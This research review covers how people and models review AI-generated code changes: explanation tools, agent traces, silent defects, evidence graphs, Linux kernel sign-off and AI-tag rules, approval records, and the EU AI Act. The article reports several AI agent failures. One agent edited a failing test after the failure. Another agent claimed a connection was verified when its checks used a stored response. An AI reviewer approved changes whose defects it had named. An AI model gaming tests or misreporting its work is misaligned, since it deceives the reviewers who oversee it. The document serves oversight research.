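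Their tool, which Meta uses for code review, infers the intent from sources such as the developer's conversation with the agent, without looking at the code. It then has a model describe what the code does and scores the mismatch between the two from 0 to 100. Keeping the two descriptions separate is sensible, because a model that inferred the intent from faulty code could describe the fault as intended. Engineers approved of 101 of the 112 intent statements they rated, but this measures whether the statements seemed right, not whether they helped anyone find errors.

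Authors who saw the mismatch score reduced it by 5.76 points more between versions than those who didn't. The effect is small and the evidence is borderline. Authors also chose whether to use the new interface, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Because the outcome was the tool's own score, the result shows that people brought their code closer to the intent the tool had inferred, but not necessarily that the code had fewer defects.

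Directing reviewers to specific lines helps only if those lines contain the errors. Another part of the tool is meant to pick out a few places in a change that most need attention. In a test on 208 changes with known problems, its top five choices included the location of a real defect in 9.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer. Even with this improvement, a reviewer who looked only at the suggested places would miss the known defects in about nine of ten faulty changes.

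The PolicySummarizer experiment is still the best evidence that an explanation can make people more accurate. It used computed summaries of security policies to automate the most laborious part of the work. A model's prose explanation of a program usually comes with no measure of how closely it matches the code.

Meta has also begun to let some authors merge changes without prior review by another person, after they have seen the tool's explanations and confirmed that the change is correct. These changes had passed the tool's quality checks, and Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to them. However, developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. Changes were not randomly assigned to the two routes, so the gap may reflect the kinds of change or authors involved. Until someone runs a randomized comparison, the higher revert rate is a reason to use explanations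 to guide a second reviewer rather than to replace one.

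## Do logs, test results and other evidence help reviewers catch errors?

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of respondents said they require more evidence for AI pull requests than for human ones. Reviewers can check a change against a log or test result, which they can't do with an explanation. This evidence helps only if they look at the relevant part and understand it. Experiments show that people often overlook the relevant part or misunderstand it, and that extra evidence can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

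### Following an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user, so they checked answers and purchases, not code. They saw a trace, which showed the agent's steps through written descriptions and screenshots of the pages it had visited.

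In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate, which only three participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed a trace that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. Participants found the traces long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

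The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half for the others.

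Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited the right website and looked for a price, but not that the agent misread the price.

For the third study, the researchers used a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the steps and screenshots behind it. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

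| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy improved from 35 to 37 right judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra right judgments came from correct answers, which a few people had rejected when they saw only the ordinary trace. The new interface therefore didn't help this group catch more errors, but it made them more confident about the ones they missed. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the evidence that misplaced confidence rose is also weak.

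Green check marks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers prepared the list of requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met got a green mark. This made the agent's claims look like validation evidence. Teams that build similar displays for code should show a green mark only when a test or another independent check supports it.

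### Finding a fault in a log

A better display helped people who had a specific question about an agent's work. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding session as a graph. Each node is an action, such as reading a file or running a command. Arrows show the order of the actions and their dependencies, and failed actions are red.

The 20 participants, who had all used coding agents, answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten excerpts from real sessions. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Participants saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five as the plain text log of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace runs on. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of the questions correctly and took an average of 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds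 with the log. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

These questions told participants what to look for, whereas a reviewer of a pull request doesn't know whether there is an error to find. Nobody asked the participants to approve or reject any code, either. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) has a similar limit. It reports that structured explanations did better in a human evaluation than explanations from a general-purpose model, but they explained sessions that had already failed.

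The red nodes mark only what the software recorded as a failure. For the session timeout change, the failed upload test would probably be red, and the edit to the test would come directly after it. If the agent had never run that test, the graph would have no red node, but the defect would still be there. A red node can also be harmless. One VibeTrace user found three red nodes in a session that had failed to produce a web page. The first marked a temporary limit on web searches, and later searches worked. The other two marked errors from the real cause, the agent's lack of permission to write files.

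### Where 71 attempts on faulty code went wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a defect when nothing points to it. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions and had to run checks before handing over their work. The agent produced correct code for two functions, code that failed the checks for another two, and code with a silent defect, which passed the checks, for the remaining two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

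In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a $20 charge followed by a $20 refund would reveal the error, because the total should be 0 but the code returns 20. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts on silent defects. They used recorded actions and messages to work out how far each participant got.

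| Stage reached | Attempts | What happened to those that went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the required checks | 71 | 6 relied on these checks alone |
| Did some further checking | 65 | 23 checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the example; 2 repaired the defect without a targeted check |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 checked a different risk from the one that mattered |
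| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 did not recognise what it meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to repair it |
| Repaired the defect | 26 | |

Participants repaired the defect in 28 of the 71 attempts (39%), including the two without a targeted check. A reviewer can reject a change without repairing it, so the most relevant figure for review is the 32 attempts in which someone found the defect.

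Of the 43 attempts that failed, 29 ended before the participant had checked anything specific to the task. Many of these participants had still been busy, for example asking the agent to check its own code, or having it write tests and then running them without considering what the tests left out. This activity would look like careful review in a log.

In five attempts, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. This was less common but more troubling. In the refund example, they would have run the right test, seen 20 and moved on. An investigator could later find the proof in the log, but it didn't help the person who created it.

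People recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 attempts that produced evidence of it, but they had mostly chosen the test themselves and had some idea of the right result. A reviewer who is given the same output from the start, among 20 others, might overlook it more often. Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the evidence, so their study can't establish what would prevent the checking failures it found.

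### Confidence, feedback and earlier failures

In 34 of the 43 attempts where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of success than their confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they repaired and 5.8 minutes on the rest, though some of the extra time went into the repair.

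Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat related to whether they repaired a defect. Of the 16 who repaired one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the one they repaired. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had actually worked. They then repaired silent defects in 18 of 35 attempts, up from 10 of 36. They did extra checking no more often than before, but more of it was relevant. They also recognised the evidence in 19 of the 20 attempts that produced it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. Practice may explain some of this improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant concluded from the results that the questions might contain a trap. In ordinary work, reviewers seldom find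 out this quickly that they have approved a faulty change.

Failed checks may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants repaired a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came directly after a task with failed checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, finding one bad change would do little to help a reviewer catch others later in a queue where most changes are sound.

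The overall success rate depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants repaired 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in another task. Success rates also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference.

### Language models as reviewers

Several recent studies gave different kinds of evidence to language models that acted as reviewers. These studies do not show what people would do, because a model doesn't get bored by a long log and can misread a short sentence that any programmer would understand. But researchers can use models to try many kinds of evidence on hundreds of changes and find out which are worth testing on people.

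*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 154 attempts by the model GPT-5.4 to solve real problems in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed tests that the model never saw. The most common fault was an omission, in 76 cases. In one case, the model had to make the web framework Django reject any setting other than true or false. It added a check that looked right, but the code still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

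Six models, most of them small or old, reviewed the attempts. With the complete trace, none of them reached its best balance between catching faulty changes and accepting sound ones, and one caught only 17% of the omissions.

Telling the reviewing models what was missing helped far more. The researchers removed one piece of logic from each of 15 correct solutions. When told what was missing, GPT-4.1 caught all 15 errors, up from 8, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also caught all 15, up from 1. An empty section in the same format did not have this effect. The result shows that even a weak reviewer can use a correct hint. But the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it, and the result doesn't show who would supply the hint for a real change.

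Software that organised the evidence and listed possible problems, without checking whether they were real, was a poor substitute for test results. With these lists, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the faulty changes in the main test but also rejected 62% of the sound ones. With the results of the hidden tests, it made no mistakes. This result is close to circular, because the same tests had determined which changes counted as faulty, so it is best read as an upper limit on what perfect evidence could achieve. Even with the hidden test results, Llama-3.1-8B rejected some correct changes on the grounds that the tests had failed, while citing the line that reported a pass.

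Guo and colleagues also tried evidence that a team could obtain in practice. A model wrote a new test for each change, and the researchers kept the test only if it failed on the old code. Changes that passed their test were sound 30% of the time, and changes that failed it were faulty 82% of the time. Both figures are only slightly better than chance. About 74% of all the changes in this part of the study were faulty, so accepting changes at random would have been right 26% of the time and rejecting them at random 74% of the time.

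The full procedure, which passed unresolved cases to a small model, rejected 76% of the faulty changes and 66% of the sound ones, so a team using it would reject good changes almost as often as faulty ones.

Models can also find a defect and approve the change anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong changes. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 of these changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. The researchers did not establish why. This resembles the five attempts in which people overlooked evidence they had produced, although the causes may be different. A person who relies on an AI reviewer should therefore read its findings as well as its verdict.

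### Linking behaviour to its source

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, developed a way to organise a long session or a large body of code so that each piece of evidence stays linked to its source. They call the result an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software builds it with fixed rules and without a language model, in three steps:

1. **Evidence.** The software divides the material into small units. In a session, a unit is either one paragraph of the agent's reply or one tool call with its result. Each unit keeps its original text, an identifier and its location.
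2. **Behaviours.** Units that belong to the same activity form a behaviour. In a session, a behaviour consists of a demand, the agent's actions and its response. In code, it consists of a condition, an operation and a result.
3. **Connections.** Related behaviours form groups, and arrows connect two groups wherever the source contains an explicit relation between them.

For the timeout change, one behaviour could contain the request for a 15-minute limit, the edits and test runs, and the agent's report that all tests pass. The failed test would then appear near the claim it casts doubt on.

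The reviewing model receives only part of a code repository's graph. It selects files using the written requirements, and the software finds the groups in those files that match the requirements. The software then adds every group one arrow away and shows the result beside the relevant requirements and source code. For a session, the software keeps all the behaviours in order but separates the current task from earlier ones.

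Sun and colleagues tested eight models on two datasets related to silent defects. The first was 100 code repositories in which they had altered five documented behaviours without causing any existing test to fail. The second was 100 real sessions from the SWE-chat collection in which the developer had later objected to something the agent did. The models received each session only up to the objection and had to identify the decision that needed the developer's attention. The table gives the eight models' average scores, from 0 to 1.

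| Task | Original material | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Altered code: locate the changed lines | 0.405 | 0.558 |
| Altered code: explain what changed | 0.413 | 0.439 |
| Real sessions: cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.505 | 0.564 |
| Real sessions: identify the decision | 0.421 | 0.469 |

The graph helped most with locating altered code. Its gains on real sessions were about a third as large, but this comparison is rough because the scores measure different things. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that the altered code came with a detailed document describing the correct behaviour, while in a real session the model often has to infer what the developer would object to. Even on altered code, the graph improved the explanations very little, so a model that found the right lines did not necessarily identify what was wrong with them.

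The graph also reduced false alarms in most cases. On a balanced set of real sessions, the model GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of those that needed attention, up from 46%, and its false alarm rate fell from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that needed attention but also 84% of those that didn't, so many that developers would soon ignore its warnings.

The researchers then examined the failures of three models. In real sessions, the model had been given the relevant events every time it failed. In altered code, 23% to 31% of the failures to locate a change occurred because the selection had left out something the model needed.

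### Choosing what a reviewer sees

Selected evidence tied to a requirement seems to help reviewers more than a complete log. The specification in the web-browsing study and the missing item in Guo and colleagues' study both support this. In Luo and colleagues' earlier comparison, a short list of questions also worked better than the full transcript. Most of these findings come from models, and the human findings come from very small groups.

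For the refund defect, a useful entry would name the requirement, the test, the expected result and the actual result: "Refunds reduce the total. Charge $20, refund $20. Expected 0, got 20." It would also link to the full output. A reviewer who sees both numbers side by side is less likely to miss what they mean, though nobody has tested this on the five kinds of failure that Dissanayake and colleagues found.

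The same rule could hide the defect in the timeout change. The security team's ticket doesn't mention uploads, so software that keeps only evidence related to the ticket might leave out the failed upload test. A team can reduce this risk by always including failed commands, deletions and edits to tests. This still won't expose a problem that nobody tested for, so the selection should also list the requirements that have no evidence.

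If the agent selects which evidence to show, the result is another self-report, even if every item is genuine. Fixed rules avoid that problem but can still leave out something important, as they did in Sun and colleagues' study. Reviewers therefore need access to the complete log, protected against later changes. Participants in the web-browsing study did consult the original trace, and did so twice as often with the specification as with the flowchart.

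Even well-chosen checks may not test what they appear to test. In one of five demonstrations by Sun and colleagues, an agent had to confirm that a program could connect to an outside service. Without the graph, the agent reported success after all four checks passed, but the checks had used a stored response and the program had sent no request to the service. With the graph, the agent noticed this and reported that the connection remained unverified. The researchers picked the problems in advance and ran each demonstration only once with the graph and once without, so the demonstrations illustrate the idea but provide little evidence of how often it works.

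### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned human reviewers different sets of evidence for the same AI-generated changes and measured how good their decisions were. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists this as an open task for the field, to find out which records improve review. The records include provenance traces, validation logs and notes on the reasons for a change. Comparing four sets of evidence would be enough to answer the main questions.

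| Package | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Request, diff and results of the automated checks | How well reviewers do with what most pull requests already contain |
| The same, with the complete execution log | Whether more material helps or gets in the way |
| The same, with evidence selected for each requirement | Whether selection is better than the complete log |
| The same selection, with all failed commands and test edits added | Whether fixed rules recover what the selection leaves out |

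Each reviewer could judge eight changes, one sound and one faulty for each package of evidence. Because some defects are much harder to find than others, each change should be shown with every package, using different reviewers. The faulty changes should come from real agent sessions and pass the existing tests. In some of them, the selected evidence should leave out the decisive entry, so that the experiment measures the harm of bad selection as well as the benefit of good selection.

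The researchers would count a defect as found only if the reviewer named it, since a suspicious reviewer can reject a faulty change for the wrong reason. They would also count how many correct changes reviewers rejected and time each decision. A log of what each reviewer opened and ran would show whether a package failed because reviewers never looked at the evidence or because they misunderstood it.

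If reviewers found 40% of the defects with the basic package, the experiment would need about 170 reviews of faulty changes per package to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. If each reviewer checked eight changes, that would take about 170 reviewers. Comparing several packages with the basic one requires a stricter test and therefore somewhat more reviewers, but still well below the 385 people in Singh and colleagues' experiment on AI labels.

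Review time has to count as an outcome because a more thorough evidence package could take so long to review that a team finds fewer defects. Suppose a reviewer has two hours, a quarter of the changes are faulty, and the basic package takes ten minutes per change. She reviews 12 changes, three of them faulty, and catches 40% of the defects, or 1.2 on average. If a longer package raises her catch rate to 50% but takes 20 minutes per change, she reviews only six changes and finds 0.75 defects on average. The other six changes wait or are merged without review.

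Participants who know that the experiment is about errors will expect to find some, and half the changes in this design would be faulty. In a company where nearly all changes are sound, reviewers may stop opening the evidence after the first week. A laboratory can't reproduce those conditions, so a second trial would have to run for months in a team's own review tool, with a few planted defects and a safeguard that stops them before they reach customers. Security policies would need a separate trial whose reviewers include the people who asked for the access.

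## Who answers for an AI-generated change, and what must be kept?

Better evidence may help a reviewer decide about a change, but someone still has to answer for it afterwards. If customers of the storage service lose uploads because of the timeout change, "Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | In the timeout example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Being named | Lena Vogt, who submitted the change, and the colleague who approved it | The commit history and the approval record |
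| Being able to explain the change | Vogt, if she knows about the failed test as well as the two altered lines | Her answers to questions about it |
| Having had the power to stop it | The reviewer, and any manager who could overrule the reviewer | The merge rules and how the team applies them |
| Being legally liable | Usually the storage company, towards its customers | Contracts and the law |

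The person who approves a change may not be the person with the final say over it. Suppose a manager has promised a shorter timeout by Friday and can merge changes over a reviewer's objection. The reviewer's name is on the approval, but the manager had the final say. The AI agent's name may also appear in the change history, which helps an investigator find the session, but an agent can't pay damages or lose its job.

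### A human signature on every Linux patch

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, has some of the most closely argued rules on responsibility for AI-generated changes. Contributors email patches (proposed changes) to maintainers, who each look after part of the code. In every patch, the contributor includes a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works.

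Other lines record other roles. In Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, a small change to the kernel's AI rules, Christian Brauner signed off first as the author. Three colleagues added "Reviewed-by" lines, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, added his own sign-off. Anyone who later objects to the change can see who wrote, reviewed and accepted it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign off personally and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must never send anything itself. It must report whatever it could not do, such as building or testing the fix, because maintainers lose too much time on unverified reports.

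"Full responsibility" here means that the person who signed the patch is expected to answer questions, repair the code and live with the effect on their reputation. It doesn't mean paying for damage. The kernel's licence disclaims any warranty, so a company whose servers crash is unlikely to recover its losses from the signer. However, a false statement about the origin of the code could have legal consequences.

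### Why the kernel dropped its AI tag

For most of 2026 the kernel also required a disclosure label. The original format named the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, as in this example from the documentation:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

Brauner's patch of 1 July shortened it to:

`Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse`

He argued that naming a model gave its maker free advertising and the project little information. In the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for the longer tag. If a court ruled against one model in a copyright case, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw, the project could find the commits that might be affected. Corbet would not guess whether either use would matter. The shorter tag allowed neither use, since "LLM" (large language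 model) fits every coding agent.

The tag could still tell reviewers that AI had been involved. Jeff Layton, a developer at Red Hat, soon proposed removing it because not everyone used it and its purpose was unclear. In the discussion that followed, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, objected that he wanted to know which patches involved AI so that he could review them accordingly. If he suspected that someone had left the tag out, he could ask, and if they lied, that would be their fault. Other maintainers saw less value in the tag, and Corbet mentioned in the thread on Brauner's patch that at least one was deleting the tags before accepting patches.

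The tag lost its remaining support in October. Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives a detailed account, based partly on Corbet's report for the news site LWN. Of 18,533 changes in the cycle for version 7.3, 1,884 carried the tag, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors now use language models. That guess is about people, not patches, but even if AI had helped with only half the patches, about four in five of those would have been unlabelled. Few maintainers ever asked, some contributors didn't know the rule, and others feared a backlash.

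About 30 maintainers met in Prague on 8 October and agreed to drop the requirement. *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag. Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind by then, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, wanted a replacement. He argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even when some people ignore it, and he feared that submitters would now push back when a maintainer asked about AI. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that by that logic developers should also stop using compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and write those instructions themselves. He expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

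Torvalds's reply is a good argument against banning a tool, but Pinchart had asked for disclosure. The comparison with compilers is also loose, because a compiler translates decisions the developer has already made, while a coding agent makes some of them itself. Torvalds's point about understanding is stronger, because the tag never showed whether a contributor understood the patch, and a maintainer can find that out only by asking.

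### What kernel contributors still have to disclose

The Linux kernel project expects contributors to be open about their use of AI. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* applies when a tool created a meaningful part of a contribution, but not to spelling corrections or automatic renaming. It suggests that contributors disclose the tools they used, the parts affected and how they tested the result. If a few prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include them. For a longer session, a summary is enough. Contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review.

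Maintainers also have wide discretion over patches that meet these conditions. They may treat an AI-assisted patch like any other, ask for extra tests or a fuller explanation, put it at the back of the queue or reject it outright. A contributor may therefore get a different reception in different parts of the kernel.

The maintainers in Prague suggested putting information about AI use in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. This suits reviewers, who read that email first, but is less convenient for investigators, because the cover letter stays in the mailing-list archive while the patches go into the version history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that nobody will easily be able to tell whether a language model introduced a defect. That is a real loss in principle, but investigators could not have relied on the version history for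 this anyway, because one patch in ten carried the tag.

LPAR also argues that nobody can enforce the kernel's licence if nobody can tell which code people wrote and which AI generated. The US Copyright Office requires applicants to separate the two, and material generated by AI alone gets no protection. LPAR's conclusion seems exaggerated, since the courts haven't settled the question and the kernel contains decades of code from before language models. Still, a project that may one day have to prove human authorship has a reason to record which code AI generated, even if reviewers never look at those records.

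Torvalds tried the arrangement himself that month. He posted ten patches to speed up file reading, and wrote in the description that Claude Code had produced the code, the tests and the first draft of the text under his direction. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before. Torvalds is as well placed as almost anyone to take full responsibility for kernel code, and he still needed other people to check it. The handover also shows why a record should name the current owner as well as the original submitter.

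### Projects that restrict or ban AI code

Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Its council cited copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The operating system NetBSD treats code from language models as "tainted" and admits it only with written approval from its core developers. iXBT's *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026) calls this a ban, and it may work like one, but the exception matters for accountability because the written approval shows who decided to admit the code.

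A ban makes it simple to reject a patch that is openly AI-generated. It does little about a contributor who doesn't disclose using AI, since reviewers can't reliably recognise AI-generated code. Gentoo's ban therefore depends on honesty as much as the kernel's tag did, and a contributor who breaks the ban has more reason to destroy the session transcript.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. These figures don't support the claim in Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions.

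### What reviewers want before they start

Project rules set out what contributors must do, but each reviewer also decides how much effort a change deserves. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, published in October 2026, surveyed 239 respondents about this stage. Its central idea is "reviewability debt", the work left to a reviewer when a generated change arrives without a rationale, validation or a responsible owner. Even a correct change can carry a large debt, because the reviewer still has to verify it.

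Only 19.2% of respondents apply the same entry conditions to AI-authored pull requests as to others. The rest mostly want evidence that somebody has prepared the change.

| Before starting a detailed review of an AI-authored change | Share |
|---|---|
| Automated checks or tests must pass | 66.5% |
| The description must state a clear intent | 56.9% |
| A known person must be going to maintain the code | 41.8% |
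| The submitter must include an ownership statement | 32.2% |

| Reasons to postpone or skip the review | Share |
|---|---|
| Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| Very large change that nobody has divided up | 51.0% |
| Behaviour changes without tests | 51.0% |
| Unfamiliar code without context or rationale | 46.4% |
| Contributor hasn't answered earlier comments | 33.9% |

A vague description puts off more respondents than missing tests do. That makes sense if they read the description first and the submitter could improve it in five minutes. Their reaction also encourages submitters to have a model write a more specific description, which can still be wrong.

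In written answers, respondents said they held the submitter accountable rather than the model. One reviews "the submitter's work, not the model's output". Among the 195 substantive answers about communication, 28.7% concerned human ownership, and 24.6% described little difference, or even efficient reviews, when a trusted person took responsibility for the AI's work. But 27.7% described a colder tone. Several reviewers had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output, and one first asks newcomers to show they understand the change.

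This may be a fair way to ration attention, but projects could lose some future maintainers. A newcomer who used AI carefully may get a checklist instead of the lesson they would once have got. Respondents didn't favour closing such requests automatically, and 80.8% chose at least one form of special handling for newcomers whose AI-assisted contributions looked careless.

These are again self-reports, and repository studies that the paper cites suggest that actual practice is looser. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that people who get involved often steer the agent instead of judging its code independently.

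### The objection that an approver is only there to take the blame

All these rules put a person's name on the change, which can lead to misplaced blame. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to land on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the human protects the system by absorbing the blame.

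Code review fits the description closely. Suppose a reviewer has 90 minutes a day to review 18 pull requests from agents, or five minutes for each. If she approves the timeout change in that time, without the session log, she won't know about the failed test. When customers complain, the company can blame her carelessness because her name is on the approval. The company could also double the agents' output without hiring another reviewer, and every change would still have a named approver.

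Without named approval, nobody has a personal reason to refuse a bad change, which explains much of the kernel's approach. But that reason is useful only if the approver can recognise a bad change and is free to reject it. Approvers should therefore have enough time to examine the change, the authority to stop it, and evidence that bears on its risks. A manager who withholds any of these should answer for the consequences.

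Even a capable reviewer who has all three will be unable to review some changes. If an agent submits 5,000 lines that no one can follow, the reviewer must be free to reject them without first finding a bug. Some silent defects will also get through because even a careful reviewer had no realistic chance of finding them. In those cases the record ought to be enough to clear the approver, and the team should look at its tests or its use of agents instead.

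### What an approval record should contain

Most review platforms store a name, a time and a verdict. Those details are enough to assign blame, but not to work out whether the approver deserves it. A fuller record for the timeout change might look like this (the details are invented):

| Entry | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Commit 7c1e0b4 | Which code the decision covers |
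| Reviewer and expertise | Tom Adler; maintains the login code, has never worked on uploads | Whether the right person reviewed it |
| Evidence supplied | Request, diff, results of automated checks; no session log | What the reviewer could have known |
| Evidence examined | Read both altered lines; ran the original upload test, which failed | The grounds for the decision |
| Time | Request arrived on Tuesday; decision due on Thursday; 11 other reviews waiting | Whether a careful review was possible |
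| Authority | The change can't merge without this approval; the head of engineering can override it in writing | Who could have stopped the change |
| Decision and scope | Accepts the 15-minute limit; rejects the edit to the upload test | What the reviewer answers for |
| Remaining doubt | The security team must decide whether an upload counts as activity | Who accepts the remaining risk |

The record has to identify the exact version approved, because later commits can make the approval out of date. Teams should also keep records of refusals and overrides. If a reviewer has approved 900 changes and refused none, an investigator would want to know whether the submissions were all good or the reviewer had no real power to refuse them.

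For a routine change, it is probably enough to record the version, the decision and the evidence supplied, and software can fill in all three. For the time entry, the deadline and the number of reviews waiting are more useful than the seconds each reviewer spent on a page, because they describe the conditions the company created. Reviewers would also soon learn to leave pages open if a platform measured their time.

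### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has rules on logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems that resemble these proposals. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national laws can require a different period.

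Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These requirements are close to the reply to Elish's objection, although the Act doesn't set a minimum time for each decision.

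A coding assistant is not high-risk in itself, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, can also be high-risk. Writing software falls into neither category, so Article 12's logging requirement does not apply to an agent that changes a session timeout.

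The product that the agent helps to build can be high-risk. If a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, the Act requires logs of how the scoring system operates, whether a person or an agent wrote its code. Those logs wouldn't show which agent changed a line of the program. The system's technical documentation comes closer to recording this because it must describe how the provider developed the system, including third-party tools where relevant. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. A company might also create a high-risk system by accident. Using AI to evaluate developers' performance from the agents' session logs could fall under the Act's rules on AI in employment.

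Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the duties start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers have since negotiated a delay to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so a company planning around these duties should confirm its date in the amended text.

### What auditors look for

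Many companies that write software with agents must meet change-control standards long before the AI Act affects them, and these standards apply whether a person or an agent makes the change. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires a documented reason for each change to a live system, an assessment of its effect on security, approval by an authorised person, tests, and a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails. The criteria for SOC 2, a common type of audit for cloud services, require a company to authorise, document, test and approve its changes. The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, includes reviewing proposed changes for their security impact and keeping records of the changes.

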